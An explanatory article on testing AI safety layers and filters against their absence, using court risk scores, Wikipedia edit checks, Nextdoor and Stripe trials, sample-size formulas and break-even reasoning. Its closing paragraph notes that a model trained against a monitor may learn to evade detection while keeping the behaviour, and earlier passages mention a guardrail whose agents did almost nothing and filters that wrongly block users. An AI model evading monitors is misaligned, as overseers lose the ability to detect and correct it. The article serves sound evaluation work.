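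No group had its cases decided by the score alone, but the researchers could compare the score's recommendation with the judge's decision in every case. Judges who were not shown the score departed from its recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the score recommended cash bail and the judge released the person on a signature, so the outcome is on record. In the other 89, the judge imposed bail against the recommendation, so the outcome of a release is unknown. Allowing for every possible outcome in such cases gives upper and lower bounds on how the score alone would have performed.

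The table gives the results for new arrests. The last row, from the *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compares judges with a policy of never imposing cash bail.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge with the score, against judge alone | No detectable difference in errors |
| Score alone, against judge alone | More unnecessary bail, with no clear difference in missed risks. Judge better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed risk |
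| Never imposing cash bail, against judge alone | No cash bail better if unnecessary bail is more than about twice as bad as a missed risk |

The first result is weak evidence that the score has no effect. The standard error on the overall error rate was 3.6 percentage points, so seeing the score could have raised or lowered that rate by about 7 points. The researchers calculate that a trial of 2,000 cases would detect a true difference of 5 points only 30% of the time.

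Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%, whether or not they saw the score. According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the score "yields worse classification performance", but for new arrests this is established only if unnecessary bail is considered substantially worse than a missed risk. The evidence is stronger for new violent crime. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge did better even if unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a missed risk. They also had Llama 3, an older language model, make the decisions. Like the score, it was harsher than the judges, and it made more errors overall.

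The trial has its own assumptions. One is that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, which would be false if judges told arrestees their scores and this changed how they behaved. Another, as in the kidney-alert trial, is that what judges learn from the scores in some cases doesn't affect their decisions in the others.

The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The documentation for *aihuman*, the researchers' software, describes an earlier release of these data as serving only to illustrate methods. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the trial's final report, which is the better source for judging the score itself.

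### Why the two studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that Dane County judges did at least as well as the risk score at avoiding unnecessary bail. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score's actual recommendations, including how often it recommended bail. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still do more harm because its threshold for recommending bail is too strict. Comparing the Dane County score with the judges at equal rates of cash bail would show whether that happened there.

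The same distinction matters for AI filters. If human reviewers improve on a filter only by being more lenient across the board, the developer could get the same improvement by raising the filter's threshold. Reviewers do better than a higher threshold only if they pick the right cases to overrule.

### Aims that the outcome leaves out

A judge may knowingly release a riskier defendant because the defendant has children to care for or would lose a job in jail. If judges give weight to such hardships, a higher misconduct rate may reflect a different aim rather than poor prediction.

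In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also tested several other aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse in every subgroup they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate ones were probably not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

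These checks make the objection less likely to explain the whole result, but they cover only aims that the researchers could measure. The risk reports they describe don't include defendants' family circumstances, for instance. The law also can't show what judges actually care about. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that recommendations change the negative consequences of a decision for the judge. These may include blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

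Both findings support the view that judges pursue other aims, but the public has little reason to protect a judge's aim of avoiding blame. A judge who detains people out of caution before an election harms them even if the misconduct rate stays the same.

Another limit of the Dane County measure is that it counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been arrested again after release on a signature, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say that removing the limit generally requires stronger assumptions. If bail often fails to prevent new crimes, their comparison makes both the judges and the score look more useful than they are, and the case for never imposing cash bail is stronger than it appears in the table.

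## How to test a safety layer against its absence

Angelova and colleagues could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved only because the court happened to assign cases to judges almost at random. A developer can create that kind of randomness on purpose. Testing a safety layer takes five steps, and the developer should complete all of them before looking at any results:

1. State the intervention and the baseline. Specify what happens when the layer fires and what would happen in its place.
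2. Choose outcomes that cover safety, usefulness, cost and what people do after a block.
3. Pick a design that produces comparable cases with and without the intervention.
4. Set the number of cases and the rule for stopping early.
5. Decide which results would remove the layer.

The description of the intervention should include the threshold, the wording of any message and whatever replaces a blocked answer, because changing any of these can change the result. In *RESCUE*, for example, the robot alarms did much less damage when they triggered a scripted recovery instead of a reset.

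### Outcomes that point in different directions

A trial on Wikipedia shows why measuring one outcome is not enough. Reference Check, a fixed-rule tool that does not use AI, interrupts inexperienced editors who try to save new text without a source and asks them to add one. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, enabled it for a random half of users on 11 language editions, and Neisler (2024) reports the results in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*.

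| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| New-content edits published | 10,875 | 10,072 |
| Of these, edits that added a reference and lasted 48 hours | 2,061 (19.0%) | 4,275 (42.4%) |

The share of edits that other editors undid within 48 hours also fell, by 8.6%. But editors who saw the notice completed 10% fewer of their edits than editors in the other group who would have seen it, and 24.3% fewer on phones. If the two groups were equally large, the total number of edits that lasted probably fell too. The drop in undone edits would outweigh the drop in publishing only if other editors had been undoing nearly half of all new edits. Whether the notice helped therefore depends on how much more a referenced edit is worth than an unreferenced one.

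Testers should also measure outcomes for everyone in each group. Neisler found that people who saw the notice and saved an edit were 16% more likely to return in their second month and make an edit that lasted. But the notice may have driven away less committed editors before they saved anything. The remaining editors would then be more likely to return even if the notice had motivated nobody.

People who leave after a block are the easiest to overlook. Alexeenko, a former Airbnb engineer, advises fraud teams to measure the effect on "silent sufferers", the good customers who never complain. An AI company could contact a random sample of blocked users a week later and ask whether they reworded the request, gave up or went elsewhere. It should ask similar users it did not block the same questions. Harmful behaviour can move elsewhere too. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), which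 reviews earlier studies of moderation, notes that bans on Reddit can reduce harm there but may displace it.

Evaluators also need a category for runs with no clear result. Asif and colleagues sort agents' runs into safe completions, correct refusals, unsafe completions, over-refusals and "indeterminate" runs, which a broken tool or another fault cut short. If evaluators report the indeterminate runs with and without the safety layer, readers are less likely to mistake a change in the number of scored runs for a change in safety.

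### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it identifies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How often the layer fires on real traffic, and how often it is right | It gives no information about the effect of acting |
| Random holdout, in which a random share of users or cases has no layer | The net effect on every outcome that the developer records | It leaves some cases unprotected, and effects can spread between the groups |
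| Random release of flagged, low-severity cases | What flagged cases lead to without the intervention | It excludes severe cases and cases the layer never flags |
| Staged rollout in random order | The net effect while some groups are still waiting | The comparison ends once everyone has the layer |
| Paired runs of the same task | The net effect, with less variation between tasks | It needs repeatable tasks, and individual recoveries and disruptions include ordinary variation between runs |
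| Branching from a saved state | The effect of each action at one moment | It needs a simulator or an exact copy of the environment |
| Random or sham interventions | Whether the layer's choice of cases, or the content of its feedback, matters | They do not show whether the layer is better than nothing |

Paired runs, branching and sham controls suit AI agents because software can repeat a task. Testers still need to measure usefulness as well as safety. For example, the guardrail with reversed forecasts had the best safety scores because the agents under it did almost nothing.

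Shadow mode takes few resources and disrupts nobody. Unlike a working filter, it shows what happens in flagged cases when nobody intervenes, but it doesn't show what happens when the safety layer does intervene. A critic running in shadow mode on the MiniMax agent could have made excellent predictions, and the developer would still have had no warning that acting on them would cut the agent's success rate by more than 25 points.

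Shadow mode is more useful inside a randomised trial. In the Reference Check trial, the software tagged edits in the control group that would have triggered the notice, so Neisler could compare them with the edits that did trigger it in the treatment group. Wilson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their silent kidney alerts.

### A random holdout on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of filters for offensive content on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial compared 50,000 users who had the filter with 50,000 who did not. Nextdoor introduced the first filter in five waves in 2022 and randomised users within each wave. This filter hid comments only after someone had reported them, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second filter, introduced in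 November 2023, scored posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them, and it cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

Neither filter detectably changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts they created. Among the other outcomes, only the average toxicity of the comments people saw changed, falling slightly in the second trial. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that a weak filter can't explain the lack of effect, since the much stronger one gave the same result.

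That argument is weaker than it looks, because there was little to filter. Users without the second filter saw an average of 0.085 offensive posts and 0.237 offensive comments, apparently over the whole 60 days. The filter removed an average of about 0.25 of a view per user, so most people had nothing to react to. The separate analyses of users grouped by how active they were and whether they had seen offensive content before are better evidence, and they also found no change in behaviour.

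The trial could also miss effects on the people whose posts the filter hid. Nextdoor randomised individual readers, so neighbours in the control group could still see a hidden post, and its author lost less of their audience than they would in a full rollout. Randomising whole neighbourhoods would fix this.

The kidney-alert trial had a similar weakness, because its software randomised patients instead of doctors. For medical prediction models, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers have the model and others do not. Such trials need more cases because each caregiver's cases tend to resemble one another:

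increase in sample size = 1 + (cases per person − 1) × share of variation that lies between people

If each reviewer handles 100 cases and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between reviewers, the trial needs about three times as many cases (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98) as it would if outcomes were independent.

### Letting some blocked payments through

A company that will not switch off a filter for a whole group of users can instead release a few flagged cases at random. Manapat, then a manager at the payments company Stripe, described this method in the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Stripe scores every payment for fraud risk and blocks the risky ones, which creates the same selective labels problem that the court studies faced.

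In Manapat's made-up example, a filter blocks the 100,000 payments out of 1,000,000 that score above 50. The company releases a random 5% of the blocked payments, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 blocked ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent, and the filter's precision is 80%. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through. The filter therefore detects 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

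Releasing obvious fraud is expensive, so Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold and very few with high scores. Analysts then weight each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. A payment with a 20% chance counts as 5, and one with a 0.1% chance counts as 1,000, so a surprising result from a single payment that was unlikely to be released can shift the whole estimate. Manapat also suggests treating the deliberate losses as a budget, such as $10,000 of fraud a month.

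On real traffic, precision may be much lower than the 80% in this example. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and Stripe's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures describe the same traffic, wrongful blocks are about as common as fraudulent payments, so at most about half of the blocks are correct.

The results of random release would be harder for AI companies to measure, because they rarely learn what someone did with an answer. Stripe eventually learns the outcome of a payment, since cardholders usually dispute fraudulent ones within a couple of months. An AI company would have to follow up with users and ask experts to grade the released answers. It should also limit random release to categories where the worst outcome is mild, such as requests that a filter flags as rude.

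### When nobody randomised

A fixed threshold can sometimes substitute for random release. Cases just above it should closely resemble those just below it, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the intervention. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) used this method on Facebook and found that deleting a comment reduced its author's later rule-breaking. But the method measures the effect only at the threshold, where cases are most ambiguous. Facebook was also already hiding comments just below the threshold, so the study compared deleting comments with hiding them rather than with leaving them alone.

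Before-and-after comparisons are much weaker evidence than comparisons with a control group. In early 2025, Meta switched off some automated moderation systems that made too many mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the number of moderation mistakes in the United States halved. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to more sharing of such content, but without a control group nobody can tell how much each contributed.

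The measure itself can also change. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appears to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to a change in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. The same change would have affected a simultaneous control group, so the comparison between the groups would have remained fair.

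### How many cases a test needs

For two separate groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula is:

cases per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventions that a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Under the formula, detecting a fall from 60% to 57% requires 7.85 × (0.2400 + 0.2451) ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,200 cases per group.

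If the developer can run every task both with and without the layer, only the pairs with different outcomes matter:

pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs that differ ÷ (difference in success rates)²

If a fifth of the pairs differ, detecting the same fall takes 7.85 × 0.20 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,740 pairs.

| Fall in success | Cases per group, separate groups | Pairs, if a fifth differ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 160 |
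| 60% to 57% | 4,200 | 1,740 |
| 60% to 59% | 38,000 | 15,700 |

By the same formula, a pilot of 50 paired tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Running each task several times helps less than adding new tasks, because repeated runs of a task share its difficulty. Pairing saves little if outcomes vary mostly by chance. When the agent in the section on critics was compared with itself, nearly half of the pairs differed, so a paired test would need almost as many pairs as an unpaired test would need cases in each group.

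Testing is also harder when a layer rarely fires. Suppose it flags 5% of cases and lowers success on those by 3 points. Success across all cases falls by only 0.15 points, and detecting that would take about 1.7 million cases per group. If the layer also runs in shadow mode on the control group, the developer can compare only the flagged cases. This takes about 4,200 flagged cases per group, which means collecting 84,000 cases per group. However, this comparison misses any effect on unflagged cases.

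The developer should also decide in advance how many times anyone will check the results. If the safety layer makes no difference, someone who checks five times at even intervals and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of reporting an effect. A simple remedy is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a P value below 0.001, and apply the ordinary 5% test only at the end.

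Rare events need a different calculation. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. A test of 300 cases with no harmful events is compatible with a harm rate of up to 1%. To show that harm occurs in fewer than one in a million cases, a developer would need about three million cases with no harmful events.

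### Deciding in advance what removes the layer

The Wikimedia Foundation wrote down its decision rules before it tested Tone Check, which uses a model to detect promotional or biased wording and asks the editor to reconsider it. According to Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, any of these results would pause the rollout:

- Editors who see the warning complete at least 20% fewer of their edits.
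- Other editors undo more of the edits that triggered the warning, or administrators block more of the people who saw it.
- The warning makes no difference to the wording of published edits.

The last rule is unusual and sensible because it requires the layer to show a benefit as well as no harm. In interim results, Wikimedia Foundation staff found that editors completed 66.7% of edits with the warning, compared with 68.3% of control-group edits that would have triggered it. The relative fall of 2.3% was far below the limit. The Foundation later switched the warning on by default at the partner Wikipedias, according to one of its task lists.

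The plan also set no minimum size for an increase in undone edits, so a chance difference could have paused the rollout. It didn't specify whether the 20% limit applied to each group of users. This matters because, under the same limit, Reference Check would have passed overall, with a fall of 10%, but failed on phones, with a fall of 24.3%.

When a developer expects a layer to prevent harm without making the service more useful, it should test whether the layer reduces usefulness by more than a margin chosen in advance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The layer passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough to pass.

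The second Nextdoor trial allows such a test. Average visits per user rose by 0.087 less with the filter than without it. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from a loss of 0.31 visits to a gain of 0.14, on an average of about 12. The interval includes losses of up to 2.6%, so the filter passes if Nextdoor can accept losing 5% of visits, but not if it can accept only 1%. Testing a tighter margin requires more cases. With a success rate of 60% and no true effect, a margin of 3 percentage points requires about 4,200 cases per group, and a margin of 1 point requires about 38,000.

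An average can hide harm to one group, as in the kidney-alert trial, so the plan should name a few subgroups in advance, such as new users, people writing in other languages, and professionals whose work resembles misuse. Checking ten independent subgroups at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false finding. A test also needs four times as many cases to detect a difference in effect between two equal halves of the users as to detect an overall effect of the same size. A surprising harm in one subgroup is therefore usually a reason to run a second trial there, and to suspend the layer in the meantime if it guards only against mild harms.

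### Severe harms that nobody can leave unguarded

None of these designs is acceptable if a single unguarded case could lead to mass deaths. In a trial with two groups of equal size, at least six catastrophes would have to happen, all in the group without the layer, before the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Developers can measure how much a safety layer hinders legitimate users without removing its protection against dangerous requests. For example, they can lift restrictions on school biology questions for a random half of users while blocking dangerous topics for everyone. They can also give an agent harmless versions of dangerous tasks. Asif and colleagues built "safe twins" that match prohibited tasks but involve only permitted actions. These tests don't measure how much severe harm the layer prevents.

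The developer can then report a break-even value, meaning the amount of harm the layer would have to prevent to justify its measured costs:

break-even number of harms = measured costs ÷ damage from one harm

The made-up filter wrongly blocks about 5,000 of every million requests and correctly blocks 95. If the average loss from a wrongful block, estimated from interviews, is $4 and running the filter costs another $10,000, the measured costs are about $30,000 per million requests.

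| Damage from one harm | The filter must prevent one harm in every … requests | Share of correctly blocked requests that must otherwise have led to harm |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3.3 million | 1 in 320 |
| $10 million | 333 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| $1 billion | 33 billion | 1 in 3.2 million |

Seeing no harm without the filter would hardly help the company decide whether the filter is worth having. In the middle row, the company would need about a billion unfiltered requests without a single harm to show that there was too little harm to justify the filter.

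Breaking the last column into steps gives more useful evidence. Suppose one in 10 people who send the blocked requests means harm, one in 100 of those has the skill and materials, and one in 20 of those would succeed only with the model's answer. One in 20,000 blocked requests would then have led to harm, and in the middle row the filter does more good than harm. If only one in 50 would need the answer to succeed, the figure is one in 50,000, and the filter in that row does more harm than good. In the bottom row, the filter does much more good than harm in both cases.

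Each step relies on different evidence. Investigations of suspended accounts can indicate how many people meant harm. Experiments can compare how well volunteers do a harmless version of a dangerous task with and without the model. Testers can measure how often a determined attacker rewords a blocked request until it succeeds, or gets the same help from a search engine. None of this evidence is precise, but readers can use a break-even value to judge how precise it has to be. They can also replace the dollar figures with their own.

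The calculation counts only blocked requests as benefits of the filter, so it omits anyone whom the filter deterred from trying. It also omits unmeasured harms, such as research that a scientist abandoned.

### Effects that appear later

A trial that lasts a few weeks can miss slow changes in how people work. Reviewers may check less carefully once they trust a monitor, and programmers may stop reading code that a scanner has approved. To detect this, a company could give the layer to a random group of staff for several months and then withdraw it for a day. If that group misses more planted errors than colleagues who never had the layer, it has made them less careful or less skilled. Developers can also spend less effort on a model's own behaviour because they expect a filter to catch its mistakes. A company can watch for this by testing every new version of the model without the filter,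 in an environment where mistakes do no damage.

Accurate predictions can also do harm once people act on them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients the model expects to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

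In a hypothetical example of what happens to the model's accuracy, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only predicted survivors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
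| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model gets better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors *because* its use has shortened some patients' lives, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would consider the model a success.

A model can also look less accurate because it helps patients. If doctors give an effective treatment to patients the model marks as high-risk, fewer of them fall ill, and its predictions look worse. An AI monitor that prevents real failures could likewise appear to raise more false alarms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed outcomes. Their proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no fact about each patient. In more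 complicated cases, therefore, whether accuracy rises or falls is not a reliable guide to whether the model improved outcomes.

Such errors can become permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes some transplant patients from a life-support treatment because few of them are likely to survive. If the treatment later improves, the hospital won't find out, because those patients no longer receive it. Similarly, if a monitor always stops an AI agent on one kind of task, the records will never show the agent completing that task, even after a new model could do so easily.

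Training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor's signal, because the model may learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. One trial at launch is therefore not enough. Where the possible harms are mild, a company can permanently keep a small random holdout without the safety layer and compare the groups again whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the intervention.
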